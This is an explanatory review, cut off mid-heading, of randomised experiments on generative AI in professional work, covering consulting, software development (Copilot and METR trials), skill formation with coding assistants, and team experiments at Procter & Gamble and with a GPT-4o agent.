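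*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a follow-up study of more than 200 BCG consultants doing the same strategic task. It adds a third style, "self-automators", who handed most of the work to the model. Members of the team reported in Fortune (2026) that centaurs and cyborgs both produced more persuasive work than self-automators. Centaurs kept control of the analysis, so the model's wrong recommendations did not mislead them. Cyborgs sometimes asked the model to check its own answer, and some were convinced by its confident justification of a wrong one.

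This is a useful warning, because asking a chatbot whether it is sure feels like checking. But the consultants chose their own styles, so the results don't show that the centaur style protects people from error. A consultant who understood the case well may have been more likely to do the analysis herself and to get it right. Researchers would have to assign the styles at random to separate the effect of the style from the effect of understanding the case.

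### Quality that depends on the task

In an experiment in the University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* project, which ran from 2024 to July 2025, employees of the machinery maker Liebherr researched information, summarised content and developed new ideas, some with a model and some without. The model made many tasks much faster, but its effect on quality depended on the task. *The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work*, from the partner university KIT in Karlsruhe, reports the same results.

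*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) found a similar split in a field experiment. On a document task, graders scored work done with a model 17% higher, and completion time improved by 34%. On a data task, they scored it 12% lower, and the model saved no significant time. This may be because people can check what a model writes about a document against the document itself, while a wrong analysis of data can look as convincing as a right one. That explanation is a guess, but it would also fit the brand case, where the wrong recommendations were well argued.

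### Data science by people who are not data scientists

The shoe task and the brand case were the kind of work consultants normally do. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked whether a model can let people do work they don't know how to do. Their participants were also BCG consultants, most of whom reported that they had never written code. The firm would normally bring in a data scientist for the tasks they were given.

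BCG data scientists and economists at OpenAI wrote three 90-minute problems, in coding, statistics and prediction, and each consultant worked on two of them, chosen at random. The problems were hard enough that GPT-4, ChatGPT's latest model at the time, couldn't solve them without human help at several steps. Every consultant first had 20 minutes of training. One group learned to use ChatGPT and worked with it. The control group learned to use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and other public resources. The researchers compared the consultants' scores with those of BCG data scientists who did the same problems without AI, setting the data scientists' average at zero.

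The consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who already had some coding skill did as well as the data scientists on coding and statistics. Overall, though, the consultants with ChatGPT did worse than the data scientists, and the gap on prediction remained large.

After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare the model to an exoskeleton, which gives its wearer strength only while it is worn. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of experiments and other studies, also finds that performing well with AI is different from keeping the skill.

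The consultants with ChatGPT showed no sign of having learned more than the control group, who had struggled with the same problems using Stack Overflow and scored far lower. They may still have learned something, since the control group had practised too. The test also came straight after a few hours' work, so it can't show whether months of using a model on real projects could teach people more or wear away skills they already have.

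The consultants also predicted which kinds of problem GPT-4 could solve. After the experiment, those who had used it predicted less accurately than the control group and were more overconfident about its abilities. A few hours of mostly successful use had apparently led them to trust it too much. This matters for over-reliance because people who can't tell which problems a model can solve don't know which answers to check.

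The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm and a partner in the study, was more upbeat. It answered "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether generative AI could help workers expand their capabilities. Both accounts can be right. Wiles and colleagues separate what a worker can do with the tool from what she knows without it, and only the first improved. If the consultants will always have the tool, the firm may care only about what they can do with it. But it still needs someone who can tell when the code is wrong, which is hard for a person who couldn't have written it.

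The trial enrolled 986 consultants, but only 487 handed in work, and the paper's abstract counts 573 participants. The dropout and the differing counts make the results less certain. The dropout could also bias the comparison. If consultants without ChatGPT gave up more often because they found the problems hopeless, those who stayed were probably more able, and the true gain is larger than the measured one. If people gave up for other reasons, the bias could go either way.

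The other problem is that the data scientists used as the benchmark worked without a model, while in a real firm they would have one too. For a manager deciding whom to put on a project, the useful comparison is between a consultant with a model and a data scientist with a model, and the trial did not test the second. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a teamwork experiment with 791 Procter & Gamble professionals, also examined whether a model lets people work outside their specialism.

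### Who gains most

Weaker workers gained more from using a model in both Noy and Zhang's study and the Liebherr experiment. In the BCG shoe task, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the baseline task improved more than those in the top half, although both groups improved. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be a "significant equalizer" among highly skilled professionals.

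That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because some of the catching up would probably have happened without GPT-4. The published comparison of baseline and later scores covers only consultants who had GPT-4. People who do badly on one short test usually do less badly on the next, whatever tools they have, because low scores partly reflect bad luck. On the shoe task, a consultant one point ahead at baseline finished, on average, only 0.17 of a point ahead in the main task, so the baseline was a noisy guide to skill.

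Quality scores varied more among consultants who used GPT-4, although the spread should have narrowed if the model had evened out the consultants' performance. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without a model, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. Perhaps GPT-4 reduced the old differences but added new ones between people who used it well and people who did not.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a similar result from a randomised trial in which university students had to learn and apply unfamiliar technical material under time pressure. Students who were more skilled at using the model gained more, but grades and prior knowledge did not predict gains. Students are not professionals, but the trial suggests why a group can become less equal in one respect and more equal in another.

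Other trials do show levelling. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem, and the model closed about three-quarters of the gap between people with more and less education. Participants came from online survey panels and could earn up to 25,000 pesos in supermarket vouchers for good answers. The session took about 20 minutes. On a task that short, people can paste in the model's answer, and those who do will get much the same mark whatever their schooling. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) raises the concern that some of the apparent levelling in experiments like these may come from such pasting.

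Dell'Acqua and colleagues point to other studies in which strong workers gained more or weak ones lost. Among small entrepreneurs in Kenya who got business advice from a model, high performers benefited and low performers tended to do worse. In law school exams, by contrast, students at the bottom gained enormously while those at the top did worse. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that results differ on whether less or more experienced workers gain most.

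The results may differ because the tasks leave people different work to do. When the model's output is the finished product, as in an exam answer or a press release, weak performers gain most because they start furthest below the model's level. People who already know the business have an advantage when the output is advice they must judge and act on, as in running a shop, because they can reject bad suggestions. This explanation fits most of the results, but none of the experiments was designed to test it.

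### What short, set tasks can show

In the BCG experiment, GPT-4 almost certainly improved the answers on the shoe task, because several sets of graders found gains without knowing who had used it.

Experiments like this are weaker evidence about jobs than about the tasks they test, because the researchers choose the tasks and that choice largely determines the average effect. With a model, BCG's consultants produced answers of about a third higher quality on 18 questions about one shoe, but their accuracy fell by 19 percentage points on one question about brands. Combining those results into an effect on consulting requires knowing how much of a consultant's week resembles each task, which workers can't easily tell in advance. Short tasks also come with instructions complete enough to paste into a model. In an office, an analyst may spend the morning finding out what the client wants, and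 a model that writes faster saves none of that time.

The review *AI and jobs* adds that such trials leave out colleagues and institutions, and are too short to show how people adapt. They could therefore underestimate or overestimate the long-term benefits. People who had used GPT-4 for a few hours might use it much better after a year, or they might become careless with it, as the Wiles result on overconfidence hints.

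In the BCG experiment, 97.6% of the consultants who had access to GPT-4 used it at least once, and the firm rewarded quality, with no extra credit for finishing early. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that results may differ where speed is rewarded, as in a call centre. They also note that when workers can choose whether to use the technology, early adopters tend to be men and people more confident with technology, so the gains could go disproportionately to them.

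In the Liebherr experiment, people who used a model produced more similar results, which grading each piece separately doesn't show. Each summary or idea could score well by itself, but a company that asks 50 employees for new product ideas wants 50 different ideas. If the model leads many of them to the same few, the average score rises, but the best idea may get no better.

Graders also reward polish. Coherence scores on the brand case rose whether the answer was right or wrong, and the researchers could identify the errors only because they had built the case with a correct answer. The shoe task had no correct answer, and nobody made or tried to sell the shoes, so its quality gain measures what business students and design students thought of the text. Such ratings are a reasonable way to grade a consultant's draft, but they don't reliably show whether the advice would have worked.

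### Results that belonged to the models of 2023

The BCG consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand case because that version failed it. They say that new models may become able to do any task that earlier ones couldn't. Models of late 2026 can very probably handle a spreadsheet with a clue hidden in interview notes, so the 19-point loss can't be used to estimate how AI affects consultants' performance today.

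The same goes for the gap between consultants and data scientists in the Wiles trial. The trial deliberately used problems on which GPT-4 needed human help at several steps. A model that could solve them alone would presumably bring a consultant with no coding skill up to the data scientists' level or past it, and the gap would then reflect the model's ability more than the consultant's.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2025 trial on legal work in which o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, and a tool that looked up sources each raised the quality of the work. GPT-4 had brought smaller gains in earlier research on legal work. Merali's experiment measures the effect of model quality more directly, because it gave professionals one of thirteen models.

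The findings about people depend least on which model was used. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but nothing in these experiments suggests that people get better at noticing the ones that remain, and the cyborgs who gave up their doubts in response to GPT-4's arguments would face a more persuasive model now. GPT-4's weaknesses probably don't explain why the Wiles consultants learned nothing extra either. They scored higher because they didn't need to master the methods, and with a stronger model they would need to master even less.

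## Controlled experiments on software development

Researchers can measure software work more reliably than consulting, because a program either passes its tests or fails them and version control systems record when each change was made. Even so, randomised experiments have found anything from a large saving of time to a slowdown. The tools changed a good deal between those experiments, and the programmers and the work also differed.

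### Code completion in 2022 and 2023

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) report an early trial of GitHub Copilot's code completion, run in May and June 2022. They hired 95 freelance programmers online and asked each to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. They randomly assigned Copilot to 45 of them, and the other 50 could search the web as usual. A submission counted once it passed twelve automatic tests. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

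Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time on average than those without it (71 minutes versus 161). Only 35 people in each group finished, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89% less time. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

The task probably favored the tool. Programmers write a small web server almost from scratch, without needing to know a larger project, and, as Becker and colleagues point out, its code probably resembles a lot of the code the model was trained on. Peng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

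Cui and colleagues tested Copilot in developers' ordinary jobs. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to it before others. The researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails five months later raised the share to 42.5%. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, developers with an offer completed about 5% more pull requests than those without one. The standard error was 3.6 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

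The commonly quoted 26% increase is the estimated effect on developers who accepted the offer. An offer should not change the output of developers who ignore it, so any average gain must come from those who accept. If an offer raises a group's average output by 10% and 40% of the group accept, the users must gain 25% on average. Cui and colleagues also gave more weight to the weeks in which use differed most between the groups.

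| Company | Developers | Increase in pull requests among users | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26% | 6% to 46% |

Only Microsoft's result is clearly above zero on its own, and it carries almost two-thirds of the weight in the combined figure. In the *Management Science* version, Cui and colleagues warn that each experiment is noisy and that results vary between them. They also describe another Accenture trial, which was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

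Developers who had joined Microsoft more recently gained 27% to 39% on various measures of output with Copilot, compared with 8% to 13% for longer-serving colleagues. The gap appeared on every measure but was not statistically significant on any. The newer developers were also more likely to adopt Copilot and to keep using it. Evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the work, while at Accenture code compiled successfully less often.

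Cui and colleagues call their 26% gain substantially smaller than the result for the web server. The gap is wider when both results are expressed as speeds, at about 1.26 times against 2.3 times. Cui and colleagues suggest that Copilot may not suit every programming task and that writing code is only part of a developer's job.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

Neither of these studies tested agents or measured how long people took on real work. Becker and colleagues at METR did both between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code.

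Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. When it was, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among Anthropic's best models. They recorded their screens, reported their own times and took each change through the project's normal review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

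The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The estimate adjusts for difficulty using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI. Treating the 16 developers as a sample from a larger group makes the interval somewhat wider. Since the standard interval only just excludes zero, the evidence that AI slowed these developers is fairly strong but not conclusive. The evidence against the large speedup most people expected is much stronger.

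### Why they were slower

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn that the trial was too small to test any one of them firmly.

The developers' own expertise seems to have mattered most. Compared with working without AI, tasks took longest when developers said they had done similar work before or could do it from memory. One developer said an agent could not do better than him on a specialised part of the code that he maintained. Developers found the tools more useful for unfamiliar work. One, who was automating checks in a way he had never tried, thought AI had saved him three hours.

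The models were also unreliable in projects of this size. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions, and often spent time reading, testing or repairing a suggestion before rejecting it. Every developer reported having to modify the AI's code, and 56% said it often needed major changes. In the screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of working time, and waiting for it took about 4%. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but the new activities took more time than this saved.

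The models lacked some knowledge that the developers had but nobody had written down. One developer gave the example of an odd line of code that has to stay because older software depends on it. These projects also have strict standards for documentation, style and tests, so code that merely works is less valuable than it would be in a quick prototype.

The remaining cause was developers' over-optimism about AI. They could always work without it, so the tools should not have slowed them down if they had known which tasks AI would help with. They used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed, apparently because they expected it to help.

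The trial's result holds up against several objections. Times taken from the screen recordings give almost the same slowdown as the times developers reported, so misreporting is unlikely to explain it. Developers who finished every assigned task were slowed by 21%, so abandoned tasks do not explain it either. The researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Hourly pay gave the developers less reason to hurry than Peng's bonus scheme did, but it applied equally whether or not AI was allowed.

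Inexperience with the tools is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and the trial found no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer initially thought to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which many readers took as a sign that developers needed more skill with the tool to benefit. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduces the apparent benefit of experience to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether experience helps.

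The result may also depend on who agreed to take part. Developers who relied heavily on AI had reason to avoid a study that barred them from using it on half their tasks, and one participant said afterwards that he was unlikely to join another such study for that reason. This selection effect was a minor concern in 2025 but the main problem a year later.

Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows down most programmers. They expected it to do better on small new projects and unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to speed up even the developers in their study. They had already seen agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet complete the core of many tasks like those in the study, but leave out documentation and tests.

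### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the METR trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Experts who read a description of the trial also expected AI to save time. The 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they could not see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

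In Peng's trial, by contrast, programmers underestimated how much AI had helped them. Those who had used Copilot estimated a 35% gain in productivity, well below what the researchers measured. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also estimated 35%, so an hour or so of use apparently taught people nothing about how much the tool had helped them. METR's developers worked for about 30 hours each, roughly half of that with AI allowed, and their average estimate moved by only four points. Both results suggest that people's estimates of how much time AI saves them mostly reflect what they believed beforehand.

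Developers may also mistake ease for speed. Some in METR's trial said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. They may have been wrong about the time but right that they preferred working this way. These possibilities are a reason for caution about the threefold speed that technical workers reported in METR's 2026 survey.

### The trial that developers did not want to join

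METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the others came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
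|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the returning developers went from being slowed down to being sped up, but the intervals for the two trials overlap slightly, and both intervals from the second trial include zero. In the blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) combined all the developers and estimated that tasks took about 6% less time with AI.

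METR considers this data unreliable mainly because some developers refused to take part and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study. This probably hid some of AI's benefit. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Another said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand, because a coin flip might require him to do them without AI.

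Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 15% overall. If he keeps those three tasks out of the study, the researchers will measure no benefit, however carefully they randomise the rest. Some developers also failed to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they tended to abandon the harder ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

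METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks rising expectations of AI deterred them more than the lower pay did, but it can't separate the two causes because the tools were improving when it cut the pay.

Agents also made it hard to record how long tasks took. If a developer works on something else while an agent runs for 40 minutes, counting those minutes makes AI look slow, but leaving them out ignores the time the developer needs to return to the task and remember where it stood. METR considers this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks.

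TFD tried to estimate how much the missing data might matter. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, the time saving was about 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%. Assuming that half the data was missing and that the missing half resembled these favourable cases, TFD arrived at a saving of about 20%. These assumptions favour a large effect, and TFD does not present the figure as a best guess. Because the data covers only people who took part, no reanalysis of it can show whether developers who refused to join save far more than anyone who agreed.

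However, METR's developers said that when they had agents, they favoured tasks that AI does well, so the time saved may overstate the value gained. The second trial therefore makes it likely that AI was helping experienced developers by late 2025, but it gives very little idea of how much.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

The developers in METR's study found AI most useful on work they did not know well, which can also teach them something. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic that tested how using AI affects this learning.

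Their 52 participants all programmed in Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that keeps running while other parts of a program work and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. They had known about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had asked them to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

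Anthropic reports in its own summary of the trial that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library fails.

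The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance and is weak evidence of how much time AI saves. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, so the average doesn't reflect how long they would have needed. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone syntax hints so that the main trial would measure learning about Trio. This suited their purpose, but it removed some of the difficulties that AI had been solving.

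### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
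| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who used the assistant to understand Trio scored about as well as people without AI. Those who asked only about concepts also finished slightly sooner than the average person without AI. People who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code were the slowest and learned the least. They left the assistant to do the part of the work that would have taught them most, even if they felt closely involved.

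These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, just as the BCG consultants chose their styles. The more curious or able people may therefore have picked the better ways to use it. Anthropic does not claim that the way people used the assistant caused their scores. The average loss of learning is much better supported, because the experiment assigned the assistant at random.

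The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so the trial does not show whether the gap would last or matter months later. A developer who uses Trio every day would presumably learn it anyway. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The loss therefore does not seem confined to beginners.

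Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning even more, because people who use them spend less time working out what to ask. Balepur and colleagues found signs of this problem when students built a game with either an agent or a limited chatbot. Students who pasted the instructions into the agent or accepted its edits automatically tended to understand their code less well. The agent also hid differences in skill, because novices who used it submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less. Students reported understanding less with the agent but preferred it because it was quick and easy.

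Anthropic suggests that AI might speed up work that people already know how to do while hindering them in learning new skills. METR's first trial fits the claim about learning better than the claim about speed, since its developers lost the most time on the tasks they knew best. The tools have improved since then, so AI may now speed up familiar work. Few studies could show whether both effects occur in the same people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of real use mostly cover skilled workers, while experiments on learning mostly cover students and novices. Shen and Tamkin's participants fell between these groups, because they were working programmers learning something new.

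### What could replace the task-by-task trial

In METR's original design, developers chose their own tasks before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so the work was realistic and AI could not change what counted as a task. But the design requires people to work without AI when assigned to, and they are increasingly unwilling to do so. Other trials have had similar problems. Microsoft's Copilot trial ended ahead of schedule in April 2023 because developers in the control group wanted access. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so in the next pilot after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

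Becker and colleagues point out that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Even with perfect compliance, a future trial could then find a large benefit partly because performance without AI had declined. Shen and Tamkin's results make this a reasonable worry for people learning new tools, although nobody has measured this loss of skill in experienced developers over several years.

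METR is considering several alternatives. People might agree to give up AI for a few days if the experiments were short, intensive and better paid. Giving everyone the same task, as in Peng's trial, would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but the researchers' choice of task would again largely determine the result. Assigning each developer to work either with AI on everything or without it on everything would make it harder to hold back individual tasks. But even more people might refuse to join, and researchers would need many more developers, because they would be comparing different people instead of the same person's tasks with and without AI.

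Other methods have no control group. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used transcripts of coding-agent sessions to estimate how much time the agents had saved. It treats the result as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people with an agent do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Running several agents at once can raise the estimate further. Epoch AI uses language models to estimate how long engineers would have needed to produce the same code by hand. These estimates have a similar problem, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

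A more practical experiment would give everyone AI and randomise which kind they get. Balepur and colleagues did this when they compared an agent with a chatbot, and a company could do the same by giving a new model or tool to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest. Developers would have much less reason to refuse, because nobody would have to work without AI. Such a trial can measure what a better tool adds, but not how much AI helps compared with no AI. Companies would also have to delay the rollout long enough for the difference to show. The electronics manufacturer in Cui's study staggered its invitations over only about six weeks, and its estimate was the least precise of the three.

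## Experiments on teams that include a model

The programmers in those trials mostly worked alone. Many professionals work with colleagues, who know things they don't, criticise weak ideas and do some of the work. Since 2024, researchers have tested how much of this a language model can do, by replacing a colleague with a model or adding a model to a pair.

### A model in place of a colleague

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer-goods company, between May and July 2024. P&G usually starts new products in very small teams of commercial and research and development (R&D) staff. The researchers randomly assigned 791 of these professionals to work alone or in a pair, with or without a model. Each pair had one commercial and one R&D member. The model was GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July sessions. People who had it first received an hour of training.

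All participants spent a day in an online workshop, developing a proposal for a real problem in their business unit, such as oral care or grooming. The best proposals would go to the unit's leaders. Evaluators with business and technology backgrounds, who did not know how each proposal had been produced, scored it from 1 to 10.

| How people worked | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above people alone without a model | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
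|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no model | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no model | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with model | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with model | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with the model did about as well as two people without it, in half the staff time. The model raised the quality of one person's work by 0.37 standard deviations, or roughly 10% on the evaluators' scale. It raised the quality of a pair's work by only about 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.24). On average, pairs with the model did no better than individuals with it, and two people working separately would have produced two proposals instead of one.

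The researchers use these figures to estimate how much of the model's value comes from replacing a colleague. The model added 0.37 for people working alone but only 0.15 for pairs, who already had a colleague's help. The researchers therefore attribute about 40% of the gain for people working alone to general help and 60% to the model doing what a colleague would have done. They call this split indicative, and it is little more than a rough guess because the 0.15 is very uncertain.

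Proposals written with the model were also much longer. People working alone wrote almost 900 words with it, compared with about 380 without it. To address the concern that evaluators rewarded length, the researchers point out that longer proposals did not score higher among those written without the model. That is only partly reassuring, because those proposals were short, and evaluators may react differently to one more than twice as long. A better argument is that people's first rough ideas, which they wrote down before developing one of them, were also better with the model.

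### Specialists and their own fields

Without a model, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones. With the model, this difference disappeared. Pairs without a model also tended towards either technical or commercial proposals, perhaps because one member's view prevailed, while the proposals from pairs with the model were spread more evenly between the two. This second result is weaker, because the proposals from pairs without a model were barely two-peaked. Their coefficient of two-peakedness was 0.564, compared with 0.482 for pairs with the model and about 0.556 for a completely flat distribution.

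More balanced proposals were not necessarily better, since quality did not depend much on how technical a proposal was. The benefit was clearer for people who seldom developed new products. Two of them working together without a model did no better than one alone, but one working with a model gained 0.32 standard deviations. The model gave them some of the knowledge they would otherwise have needed from an experienced colleague. As with the consultants who did data science with ChatGPT, the results show what people could do with the tool, but the researchers did not test whether they learned anything about the other field.

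### Better ideas and worse choices

Each person or pair wrote down five ideas, then chose one to develop. With the model, the ideas were better on average, and the gap between the best and the worst was about the same. But people with the model were worse at choosing. Pairs without it picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people who had it and 20% for a random pick. The ideas chosen with the model were still better, because the whole set was better.

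The researchers conclude that the model mainly improves ideas, while people's judgement is still valuable for choosing among them. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second goes further than the data, because nobody tested how well the model would have chosen, and the researchers note that people may not have used it for that step. Going by the figures, working with a model may weaken people's judgement of their own ideas. The researchers suggest this may be because the model praised whatever people proposed, or because people understood ideas less well when they had not thought of them alone. A company could try having people generate ideas with a model, then choose among them with a colleague and without the model.

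People who had used the model were also 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to be in the top 10%, although their proposals were better. Many of them had kept more than three-quarters of the model's sentences, and they may have found it hard to judge work they had mostly not written. They enjoyed the day more, and those working alone reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy than people in pairs without a model, but these reactions were to a single workshop.

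### What the second person added

The second person may have mattered most for the best proposals. About 19 of the 126 proposals from pairs with a model reached the top 10%, compared with about 12 of the 155 from people alone with a model. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.06), and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. If it is real, it would matter a good deal to a company that develops only a few products each year, because such a company cares more about its best ideas than its average one.

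Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studied about 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and users vote on them. After ChatGPT's release, launches by individuals grew much faster than launches by teams, and by 2025 the difference was nearly 90%. Yet teams took a growing share of the top ranks. Teams may have more money and more friends to vote for them, so the ranks don't show that a second person made the products better.

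### Making advertisements with an agent

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) tested an agent that worked alongside a person in a shared document, whereas people at P&G consulted the model through a chat tool. In October 2024, Ju and Aral recruited 2,234 people in the United States through an online panel and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could see the workspace, send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except submit a finished ad. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had, but about 95% of those with the agent worked it out.

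Participants made 11,024 ads in total. People with the agent submitted about 5.8 each, 50% more than the 3.9 per person in human pairs. But a human pair made 7.6 ads in total, so the agent replaced only part of a colleague's output.

Ju and Aral did not test anyone working alone, so the size of that part is unclear. If one person alone could make 5.8 ads in 40 minutes, the agent added nothing, and the 50% difference only reflects how much two strangers slow each other down. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each ad before submitting it, which probably reduced their count.

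A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads made with the agent scored 0.32 points higher on text and 0.14 points lower on images, and raters were about equally willing to click on both. Ju and Aral suggest that the agent wrote well but judged images badly, while two people could argue about an image until they found one they both liked.

### Task-focused messages and delegation

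Ju and Aral attribute these results to two changes in how people worked. First, people with the agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs, and a larger share of their messages were about the task, such as instructions, suggestions and plans. People in human pairs spent more of their messages on getting along, for example apologising for a coffee break or telling a partner to take their time. Second, people with the agent delegated more of the work. The agent wrote 58% of the text, compared with the 50% that a partner writes on average in a human pair, and people with the agent made 73% fewer direct edits.

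Because the pairing was random, the experiment shows that it caused both changes. The experiment doesn't show that those changes led to the better text or the higher output, since people chose how to talk to the agent and how much to leave to it. Ju and Aral acknowledge that this part of their analysis is correlational.

The correlations explain the quality of the ads better than their number. Among people with the agent, those who delegated more had better-rated text but submitted fewer ads. Those who sent a larger share of task-focused messages had better-rated text and images. Ju and Aral say such messages also raised productivity, but their published estimates imply that a person who sent only task-focused messages made about half an ad more than a person who sent none (4.69 − 4.19 = 0.5). So neither delegation nor task-focused messages explain why people with the agent made almost two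 more ads each. A simpler explanation is that they didn't have to reach agreement with another person. In human pairs, friendly conversation was associated with more ads, perhaps because strangers needed it to coordinate.

### What real viewers did

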